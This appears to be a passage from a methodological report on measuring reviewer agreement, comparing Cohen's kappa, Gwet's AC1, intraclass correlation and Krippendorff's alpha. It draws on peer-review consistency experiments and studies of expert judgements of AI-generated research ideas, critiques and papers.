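None of these limits makes the producer pay for the review. At $150 an hour, spending three days on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would cost about $2.6 million. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the computing for all 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000. AGMAI wants companies that release results nobody understands to fund the work of understanding them, in proportion to their importance and complexity. It also wants existing non-profit institutions to distribute the money, so that the companies don't decide who studies their results.

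## Measuring how far reviewers agree

To measure how far its experts agree, the hypothetical group needs at least two of them to judge some of the same drafts. It can easily count how often their answers match, but the result is harder to interpret. Two standard measures can give 0.12 and 0.81 for the same set of answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Setting up the comparison

The experts should work alone and record their scores before any discussion. Afterwards, their scores may match only because one of them persuaded the other. In the study of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues kept the scores from before and after each discussion. They compared each researcher's revised scores with those of two others who had judged the same proposals but discussed them separately.

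Experts should also have as much time as they would for a normal review. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

Correctness, novelty and significance need separate scores. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists to rate individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists who rated the same point agreed about 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was. A single overall score would have hidden that gap. The scientists received written guidelines but no training session, so a group that trains its reviewers first might get different figures.

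Not every draft needs a second expert. Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the points for 27 of their 82 papers. The hypothetical group should choose the drafts for second review at random, because hand-picked drafts are probably harder than average. It also needs enough of them for a usable confidence interval. The table is based on the assumption that two experts agree on 80% of drafts and each accept about half, which gives a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.6.

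| Drafts with two reviews | 95% interval for agreement | 95% interval for kappa | Expert-days for the second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62–98% | 0.25–0.95 | 60 |
| 50 | 69–91% | 0.38–0.82 | 150 |
| 100 | 72–88% | 0.44–0.76 | 300 |
| 200 | 74–86% | 0.49–0.71 | 600 |

With 20 drafts, the group could hardly tell good agreement from poor. Fifty would be more useful, but the second reviews alone would take nearly four months of the group's expert time. If the group only needs to know whether agreement exceeds some minimum, it can choose the number of drafts for that purpose. For example, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, used a published table to set its sample size at 59 cases, aiming for a 90% chance of detecting a kappa above 0.5. The number needed depends on how far the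 true kappa is above 0.5.

Experts could judge each main claim in a draft separately, which would produce several comparisons per draft with less work for each. But claims from one draft are judged by the same two experts and share the same difficulties, so 100 claims from ten drafts provide less information than 100 drafts. A confidence interval calculated as if the claims were independent will be too narrow. Resampling whole papers, as Kim and colleagues did for their main results, avoids this mistake.

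### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

percent agreement = items that got the same answer from both raters / items that both rated

Its weakness is that people can agree by luck. Two raters who flip coins to accept or reject drafts will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for luck with the same formula:

(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

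Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. The top line is how far the raters did better than chance, and the bottom line is how far they could have done. The two measures differ only in how they calculate *C*. If the raters say yes to shares *a* and *b* of the items, and *m* is the average of *a* and *b*, then for yes-or-no answers:

kappa: *C* = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

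AC1: *C* = 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement raters would reach if each kept their own rate of yes answers but answered without looking at the items. AC1 assumes that raters are sure about some items and guess at random on the rest, with yes and no equally likely. Nobody can observe which answers were guesses, so Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, estimated their share from how the answers split, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing.

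Kappa and AC1 differ little when answers split fairly evenly between categories. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter by Gwet, gives an example with 100 items and two categories. The two raters agree on 75 items, placing 35 in category 1 and 40 in category 2. One rater uses category 1 for 55% of the items and the other for 40%. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49 for kappa and 2 × 0.475 × 0.525, or about 0.50, for AC1. Kappa is therefore 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

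### One set of answers, two very different scores

Measures of agreement diverge when nearly all the answers are the same. Kim and colleagues had two scientists judge whether each of 568 points made by human reviewers was correct. The scientists agreed on 84.7% of the points, yet kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81.

The answers can be reconstructed from the published numbers. Two scientists could both rate a point's significance only if both had called it correct, which happened for 470 points. Agreement of 84.7% on correctness means 481 matching answers, so both called 11 points incorrect and they disagreed on the other 87. If the disagreements split evenly, each scientist called about 90.4% of the points correct.

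| | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.904² + 0.096² = 82.6% | 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 = 17.4% |
| Observed agreement minus chance | 84.7% − 82.6% = 2.1 points | 84.7% − 17.4% = 67.3 points |
| Most that raters could gain over chance | 17.4 points | 82.6 points |
| Result | 2.1 / 17.4 = 0.12 | 67.3 / 82.6 = 0.81 |

Kappa is low because two people who labelled points at random, each calling 90.4% of them correct, would agree on 82.6% of them. AC1 is high because its formula treats such lopsided answers as a sign that the raters rarely guessed.

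The scientists agreed that 11 points were incorrect. If they had answered at random, they would have agreed on about five, so they did only slightly better than chance. When one scientist called a point incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the time. Kappa is low because they agreed so little about which points were wrong.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, would also be about 0.12 for these answers, because its idea of chance is close to kappa's.

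### Which correction to believe

Gwet's supporters think kappa subtracts too much for chance agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) report Gwet's view that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, while kappa's estimate of it can approach 100%. They prefer AC1 because it stays closer to percent agreement. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) has an example that supports them. Two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero when one rater gives every item the same score, because the observed agreement then equals kappa's estimate of chance agreement. With two possible scores, AC1 would be 0.92.

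Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give a counterexample. Suppose two raters each say yes to 90% of items and no to a different 10%, so they agree on 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, but AC1 is 0.76. Kappa is −0.11, which indicates agreement worse than chance.

Kappa can also be defended in cases like the 14 models. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts Gwet's criticism of kappa with the view of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the items are very alike. Raters who see 14 nearly identical items have almost no differences to detect, so their matching answers are weak evidence that they could detect one.

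For an organiser who relies on reviewers to catch errors, Vach and Gerke's objection is more serious. When most work is sound, a reviewer who approved everything would agree with most colleagues. In the Nature-family study, raters who each marked a random 90.4% of points as correct would have had an AC1 of 0.79, so the actual 0.81 is weak evidence that the scientists recognised the same faults.

The same study also included 340 points written by AI reviewers. The scientists' percent agreement on these was only slightly higher, but kappa was almost four times as high. The last row of the table comes from the reconstructed counts.

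| | Points by human reviewers | Points by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said correct | 470 | 273 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Both said incorrect | 11 | 25 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| When one said incorrect, the other agreed | 20% | 54% |

The scientists agreed much more often about which AI points were wrong. Percent agreement and AC1 hardly register this difference, and kappa does.

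The 84.7% agreement means that a second scientist would contradict the first on about 15% of the human reviewers' points. The AC1 of 0.81 indicates high agreement, assuming the scientists rarely guessed. The kappa of 0.12 shows that they barely agreed on which points were incorrect. It doesn't show that they were careless, or that they would agree as little on a batch with more errors. The kappa is also imprecise, since its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.22 even if the 568 points were unrelated.

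Verbal labels make the contrast look worse. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed calling a kappa up to 0.20 "slight", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary. Kim and colleagues apply the labels to both measures, so the same answers are labelled both "slight" and "almost perfect" agreement. Vach and Gerke object to using the labels for AC1 because it usually gives higher values than kappa.

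### Scores on a scale and incomplete panels

Basic kappa and AC1 treat all disagreements as equal. If reviewers rate soundness from 1 to 4, ratings of 3 and 4 count as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 4. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted version of AC1, give partial credit when ratings are close.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as marks out of 10. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from the reviewers or noise. James lists six common versions, and the choice between them can change the result a lot. Suppose one expert gives four drafts 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The experts rank the drafts identically and their marks always differ by 2, so a version that measures consistency gives 1. A version that requires the marks to match gives 0.45. If the group accepts drafts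 with a mark of at least 7, the second version is more suitable, because the stricter expert would accept one draft and the more generous expert three.

Some measures of agreement give the reliability of a single reviewer's score, and others give the reliability of the average of several reviewers' scores. If the figure for one reviewer is 0.40, the figure for the average of four is about 0.73. Both are correct, but 0.40 is the one that applies when a single expert reads each draft.

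The intraclass correlation also depends on which drafts the reviewers see. If a machine check removes the worst drafts, the remaining ones vary less and the correlation falls, even though the reviewers judge as before. Two groups can therefore compare their figures only if their drafts are similarly varied.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The user chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts, so alpha works for categories, ranks and numbers. It also allows missing scores and any number of reviewers.

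| Measure | Data it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | How often two experts both accept or both reject |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, with the same two raters for every item | Two experts mark each proof valid or invalid |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories, with the same two raters | Two experts mark soundness from 1 to 4 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories, with two or more raters | Several experts check claims that are nearly all correct |
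| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, with two or more raters | Experts give marks out of 10 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any of these types of data, including incomplete sets | Four experts each read a different part of the collection |

The hypothetical group has four experts, and different pairs would probably read different drafts. Cohen's kappa doesn't fit that arrangement because it needs the same two reviewers for every draft. When reviewers rotate but each item gets the same number of them, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger panels. If some drafts have two reviewers and others three, alpha is the better choice.

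### Preferences between pairs

Reviewers can also agree about which of two items is better while giving them different marks. Baig and colleagues measured this by turning each researcher's scores from 1 to 5 into preferences. If one researcher gives two proposals 4 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 1, both prefer the same proposal and the pair counts as an agreement. If the second researcher gives them 1 and 3, it counts as a disagreement. If the second gives both a 3, there is no preference and the pair drops out:

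agreement = matching preferences / (matching preferences + opposite preferences)

Chance agreement is 50% because someone who picks at random will pick the proposal the other person prefers half the time. Lopsided answers are not a problem here, because the order of the proposals in a pair is arbitrary. Kappa is therefore twice the agreement minus 1, so the 77% agreement that Baig and colleagues estimate for their final set of pairs corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54.

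Leaving out ties usually raises the measured agreement. The final set had 92 pairs, but the comparison researchers had no preference in seven, so the 77% covers 85. If ties counted as failures to agree, the figure would be about 72%. Treating a tie as a third possible answer would also change the agreement expected by chance. If two researchers each called 40% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, they would agree by chance on 34% of pairs, not 50%. Baig and colleagues had sensibly told researchers to expect ties and not to force a choice, but this makes the number of ties part of the result.

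Keeping only the confident judgements has a larger effect. The figures below compare proposals that answered the same research question, using judgements made after discussion and excluding ties. Judgements were filtered by confidence only for the researcher whose preference was being tested.

| Judgements kept | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence | 58 | 68% |
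| Strong confidence and scores at least two points apart | 18 | 83% |

The 83% comes from 15 matches in 18 comparisons, so one different answer would move it by more than five points. The figure also covers only comparisons where a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. Selecting those cases is reasonable for a test of AI models, which needs clear answers, but a group judging all its drafts can't expect 83% agreement.

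Even a neutral rule for dropping items can affect the measured rate of agreement. A few proposals appeared in many pairs, so Baig and colleagues cut 166 pairs to 92 by a fixed rule that ignored whether researchers agreed. When they made most of the cuts at random instead, agreement among the remaining pairs ranged from 70% to 82%.

### What a report of agreement should contain

A reader needs the raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure with its interval, and the share of each answer. The report should also give the number of items and raters, and say which items it left out and why. For the human reviewers' points in the Nature-family study, such a report could look like this:

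| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and possible answers | Is the reviewer's point correct? Yes or no |
| Items | 568 points from 27 papers |
| Raters | Two per point, from a pool of 45 scientists, with no training session |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Kappa 0.12 (95% interval at least as wide as 0.01 to 0.22); AC1 0.81 |
| Share of each answer | About 90% correct and 10% incorrect |
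| Items left out | None for correctness; 98 for significance, because at least one rater had called the point incorrect |

The report should also mention if one person supplied much of the data. In the proposal study, one researcher's preferences determined the expected answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the total of ten researchers makes the evidence look broader than it is.

For yes-or-no questions, it helps to publish four counts: both reviewers said yes, both said no, only the first said yes, and only the second said yes. Readers can then calculate whichever measure of agreement they prefer and see how often both reviewers flagged the same error.

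## What agreement to expect from expert reviewers

The hypothetical group needs to know how much agreement is normal before it measures agreement among its own experts. The longest record comes from peer review of human-written research, where qualified reviewers often disagree.

### The record for human-written research

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. All the studies predate language models that could write a paper. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.40), so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the manuscripts. Other results, measured with Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.17 (interval 0.13 to 0.21).

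Even these figures may be too high. Studies of more manuscripts found less agreement, with expected reliability falling from 0.40 for 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that journals rarely publish small studies that find poor agreement. They found no clear difference between disciplines. Hiding the authors' names made no clear difference either, but only three of the results came from journals known to do so.

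*Structured AI Integration as Quality Control for Peer Review* (2026) announces a survey of decades of research that documents low reliability in reviews of both manuscripts and grant applications. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes that conclusion. It found that reviewers at one German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection, and it argues that peer review looks unreliable partly because researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa. It favours alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, but these can hide disagreement about which papers are bad.

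### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS has twice tested agreement on the final decision by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger experiment that the 2021 chairs ran. In 2021 each copy of a paper had its own reviewers and its own area chair, the person who recommends a decision, and none of them knew that a second copy existed. The kappas in the table are calculated from the published counts.

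| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if the committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

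In both years, repeating the review with different reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Random decisions would have replaced about 77% in 2021, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Submissions rose from 1,678 to 9,122 between the two experiments, with no clear change in agreement.

The 2021 disagreement rate depends on how one counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, but this probably overstates the disagreement because both committees would have rejected most of the withdrawn papers.

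Some of the disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might be reversed, and counting those cases as agreement reduces the 2021 disagreement rate to 16.0%. When area chairs and senior area chairs later saw the other committee's reviews, 48% of their responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

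The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the shared papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Judging by citations, reviewers also seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between an accepted paper's review score and its citations, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but organisers should expect experts to agree less when picking the best three drafts from a good batch than when removing bad drafts.

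Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation in scores was individual opinion that other reviewers didn't share. A simulation based on that estimate predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted. The actual figure was about half in both experiments, so the estimate may understate how much reviewers differ. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. Its simulated committees of three reviewers disagreed about as often as the real ones did at NeurIPS in 2021, which suggests that this level of disagreement isn't peculiar to NeurIPS.

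This noise makes it hard to interpret news that an AI-written paper has passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a developer submitted 20 papers like those one NeurIPS committee rejected in 2021, a second committee would accept about three.

### Studies of AI-generated work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), an early comparison of human and AI research ideas, found that expert reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. The study recruited 79 language-processing researchers to review 49 ideas by human experts, 49 that an AI agent had generated and ranked highest, and 49 that one of the study's authors had picked from the agent's output (17 ideas were in both AI groups). Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10, spending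 an average of 32 minutes per review. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but judging an untested idea is probably no easier now.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then tested whether the other half's scores agreed. Agreement was 56.1%, where chance is 50%. By the same measure, it was 71.9% for about 1,200 papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Si and colleagues think the gap is most likely because their reviewers had no experimental results to judge. Baig and colleagues studied AI safety proposals, which also had no results. Researchers' preferences between these proposals initially matched only 53% of the time, where chance is again 50%.

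Experts can agree more closely when they judge an argument instead of a whole project. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. AI models wrote about half of them. Raters gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for qualities such as correctness, clarity and strength (how well the attack succeeds).

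In a test of agreement, four people rated all 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. Cooper and colleagues measured the average distance between ratings, giving half the weight to the overall score. The raters' first scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. After seven to eight hours of meetings and some written discussion, this distance was 0.06 to 0.07. The raters were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

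These distances make agreement look somewhat better than it was, because each rater's own scores were part of the final average. The two people who rated the most critiques differed by an average of 0.14 on the 209 they both rated. On the same critiques, OpenAI's GPT-5 differed from one of them by an average of 0.21. Many critiques in the collection were weak, with an average overall score a little over 0.3, and raters can easily agree that an obviously bad argument deserves a score near 0. Several of the raters had designed the scale, so outsiders might agree less.

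Evidence on complete papers is mixed. The HLER graders reached an average kappa of 0.67, but they were grading a mixture of good and bad outputs. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to rate 20 papers on detecting an eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their AI system wrote five of the papers and people wrote the other 15. The experts scored the papers from 1 to 5 on novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility.

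Wu and colleagues report no measure of agreement for these papers, only means and standard deviations. On coverage, for example, the AI papers averaged 3.44 with a standard deviation of 0.67. That spread combines differences between papers with differences between experts, so readers can't calculate agreement from it. In a separate test of research ideas, they say their method "ensured high inter-rater reliability", but they give no figure. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues can't be used to measure agreement either, because each agent-written paper had only one grader.

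### The results side by side

| Study | Work judged | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and colleagues | 19,443 human manuscripts | Journal reviewers in 48 studies | Mean intraclass correlation; mean kappa | 0.34; 0.17 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | 166 human papers | Two committees | Decisions that differed | 25.9% |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | 882 human papers | Two committees | Decisions that differed | 23.0% |
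| Si and colleagues | Human and AI ideas | 79 researchers | Match between halves of the reviewers (chance 50%) | 56.1% |
| Baig and colleagues | AI safety proposals by AI | AI safety researchers | Matching preferences before discussion (chance 50%) | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 52 human and AI critiques | Four to six | Distance from the final average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.08–0.13 before discussion; 0.06–0.07 after |
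| Zhu and colleagues | 200 outputs by AI agents | Three experts | Mean kappa | 0.67 |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 AI papers and 15 human papers | Ten experts | None reported | – |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 AI papers | One grader each | None possible | – |

The table can't be read as a ranking because its figures use different measures. For the same committees and papers, the 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives 77% agreement on decisions, a kappa of 0.34 and an AC1 of 0.65, and Si and colleagues put agreement at 66% on their own measure. So the HLER graders' kappa of 0.67 doesn't mean they agreed more than reviewers who matched 56% of the time. None of these studies asked experts to judge AI-written proofs.

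### Do experts agree less about AI-generated work?

Comparing reviewer agreement on human and AI work requires a study in which the same kind of reviewers judged both. Si and colleagues ran such a study, but their 56.1% agreement figure covers all the ideas together. Their published standard deviations allow a rough estimate for each group, because averaging the scores for each idea cancels much of the variation if reviewers disagree at random, but little of it if they agree.

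Overall scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90 across individual reviews and 1.16 across the ideas' average scores. With about 2.4 reviews per idea, averaging unrelated scores would have reduced the standard deviation to about 1.22, so these reviewers showed no detectable agreement. For the ideas that the agent ranked highest, the standard deviation fell only from 1.70 to 1.34, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.3. For the AI ideas picked by a person, the correlation was again close to zero.

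These estimates could easily be off by 0.2, and the order differs on other criteria. On feasibility, the correlation between reviewers was about 0.25 for the human ideas and near zero for both groups of AI ideas. The study is therefore not good evidence that experts agree less about AI ideas in general.

In the study of reviews of Nature-family papers, scientists agreed more about which points were incorrect when AI had written them than when humans had. But a review point is a sentence or two about somebody else's paper, so this may not hold for a 60-page draft.

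According to Cooper and colleagues, AI writing can make agreement harder because a model sometimes makes a correct point seemingly by accident, then continues in a way that suggests it didn't understand the point. In one such case, the raters disagreed about how much credit the critique should get. An expert who fills in the missing reasoning may see a good argument, while a stricter expert may think the model was right by luck. Human authors also write vague arguments, but they found this particularly common in critiques by language models.

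Knowing or guessing that AI wrote a piece could also change its scores. These studies dealt with that possibility in different ways:

- Si and colleagues used a language model to rewrite all the ideas in one style. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.
- Cooper and colleagues hid the source of nearly all critiques, but they say that a model's authorship was often obvious anyway.
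- Wu and colleagues removed the original fonts and layouts. They had chosen the human papers partly for their citations, however, so some experts may have recognised them.
- Kirgis and colleagues told their graders that an agent had written the papers.

None of these studies randomly assigned which reviewers were told who had written a piece, so they can't show how much knowing this affects reviewers' judgements. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues didn't know who had written each idea, and they rated the agent's top ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10). Disclosing authorship might have lowered those scores or made reviewers look harder for earlier work.

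Distrust of AI writing could raise or lower agreement. If every expert distrusts it equally, they will all give low scores and appear to agree, whether or not the work is bad. If only some distrust it, or only some recognise it, agreement falls. The hypothetical group can't hide the authorship of its drafts, since agents write all of them. It could mix in a few unpublished human drafts in the same format, without identifying them, and see whether the experts treat them differently.

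### Correctness and significance

Experts seem to agree more about whether a point is correct than about whether it matters. The Nature-family study found much higher percent agreement on correctness than on importance, but the gap exaggerates the difference, because the scientists called most points correct and would often have agreed by chance.

The conceptual arguments are better evidence because they also show what happened when the raters discussed their disagreements. According to Cooper and colleagues, large disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were true, and these were usually easy to resolve. Three large disagreements remained after discussion, and a fact-check wouldn't settle any of them. One was about what the text meant, another about how convincing a thought experiment was, and the third about whether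 the original argument had already allowed for the objection.

For example, four raters scored a critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Their scores for its correctness ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. They also disagreed about how central its target was to the original argument, and the rater who gave the highest strength score gave one of the lowest for centrality. Their overall scores were much closer, from 0.27 to 0.35. Asking for separate scores can therefore create disagreement if reviewers draw the line between two criteria in different places, so Cooper and colleagues multiply strength and centrality before they compare raters.

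Significance can still dominate reviewers' overall verdict. In the study by Si and colleagues, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting reviewers found an idea and 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. A group that mainly needs to know whether its drafts are correct should therefore ask reviewers to rate correctness separately, because an overall score may hide their agreement on correctness when they disagree about how interesting the work is.

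### How many split verdicts to plan for

A kappa from an earlier study can give a rough idea of how often two experts will disagree about accepting a draft. If both accept the same share *a* of drafts:

share of split verdicts = 2 × *a* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − kappa)

| Kappa | Split verdicts if each expert accepts half | Split verdicts if each accepts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (journal reviewers) | 42% | 31% |
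| 0.34 (NeurIPS committees in 2021) | 33% | 25% |
| 0.67 (HLER graders) | 17% | 12% |

With two three-day reviews per draft, plus discussion and corrections, the hypothetical group can handle about 5.7 drafts a month. That would produce between one split verdict every six weeks and about two and a half a month. The lower figure is probably too optimistic, because the group's machine checks would leave its experts with a less varied set of drafts than the HLER graders had. The NeurIPS figure may also be too favourable for a pair of experts, because each committee usually combined the opinions of at least three reviewers and an area chair. Until it has its own results, the group should allow time to settle about two split verdicts a month.

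## Finding why reviewers disagree and settling it

The hypothetical group can expect about two split verdicts a month, and the right way to settle one depends on why the experts disagree. A short conversation is enough if one of them misread a table, but rereading the draft won't help if both read it correctly and disagree about whether its question matters.

TASTE, Baig and colleagues' study of AI safety proposals, includes a detailed record of why reviewers disagreed. The researchers were building a test of whether AI models can judge research, so they needed human judgements reliable enough to serve as the correct answers.

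### How TASTE collected its judgements

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, each a short plan for experiments that a small team could do in about four months. It produced 80 candidates for each of the 45 research questions, and a largely automated selection cut each set to three.

The ten AI safety researchers had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them were assigned to each question. Working alone, they scored its three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as an experienced full-time researcher's) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then formed two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores.

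The table shows how often researchers in different pairs, who never discussed the proposals with each other, agreed on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred. They would agree 50% of the time by chance. The number of comparisons follows each percentage.

| Judgements kept | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |
| Weak confidence | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
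| Medium confidence | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong confidence | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Strong confidence and scores at least two points apart | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |

### What discussion changed

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Across all confidence levels, agreement went from 53% to 49%, a difference small enough to be chance. Without discussion, it was 59% among strong-confidence judgements. It was 68% among judgements that researchers had both discussed and held with strong confidence. When the scores also differed by at least two points, agreement was 83% for proposals answering the same question and 79% in 135 comparisons across different questions.

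Much of the gain therefore came from keeping the clearer cases. Only 58 of the 285 comparisons after discussion, about one in five, passed the confidence filter. In the other 227, agreement was about 44%, so a researcher from the other pair was at least as likely to prefer the other proposal. The study couldn't establish how the proposals that Baig and colleagues left out of their test compare, so those proposals aren't necessarily worse.

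Some evidence suggests that discussion also helped. With strong confidence and a gap of two points, agreement was 46% before discussion and 83% after. For proposals answering different questions, the same filter gave 59% before and 79% after. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's original score with the partner's, without discussion, agreement was 57%. If the gain had come only from having two opinions, averaging should have produced some of it.

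These are small samples. Even if all 58 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would run from about 56% to 80%, and the one around 83% from about 59% to 96%. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons but wasn't the main source of the result. That researcher's agreement with the other pair rose only from 59% to 62%, while the other six researchers who gave confident judgements reached 75% on the remaining 28.

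The choice of proposals probably lowered agreement too. The selection had removed most of the weak ideas, and 72% of scores were 2 or 3, so researchers were often comparing proposals of similar quality. A commenter on the online summary by Baig and colleagues also doubted that about ten minutes per proposal was enough to form a considered opinion.

Even very high agreement wouldn't show that the researchers had picked the right projects. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE compares judgements with expert preferences, not with how the research turned out.

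### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions, and the AI model Claude Fable 5 assigned one main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The last column of the table adds a likely way to settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading the passage |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Sharing the reference |
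| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer version |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | A ruling from the organiser |
| They expected different empirical results | 23% | An experiment, if it is cheap enough |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Other reasons | 19% | Depends on the case |

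Misreading, missed literature, confusing text and unclear scope account for 37% of the disagreements. Reviewers can often resolve these by talking, but two reviewers confused by the same sentence may agree on a wrong reading. Having the agent rewrite the sentence is safer.

Different expectations and different priorities account for another 44%, and discussion can reveal these but not resolve them. One researcher may expect a technique to work on future models while another doesn't. They can explain their reasons, but neither knows the answer. If agents can run a small trial overnight, the trial may be a better use of time than a longer meeting.

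No experiment can settle a difference in priorities. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the other thought it wasn't new enough. Each understood the other's reason, but both kept their rankings, except that the first researcher now rated the two leading proposals as equally good.

Cooper and colleagues' study of conceptual arguments found a similar mix of causes. The raters' largest disagreements mostly came from different readings of a text or different ideas of how much detail a critique needs to refute something. After the raters met, their scores in nearly all of these cases were within 0.3 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case they agreed closely on how strong a critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Reviewers of research could likewise ask whether a draft supports its conclusion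 before asking whether they believe it.

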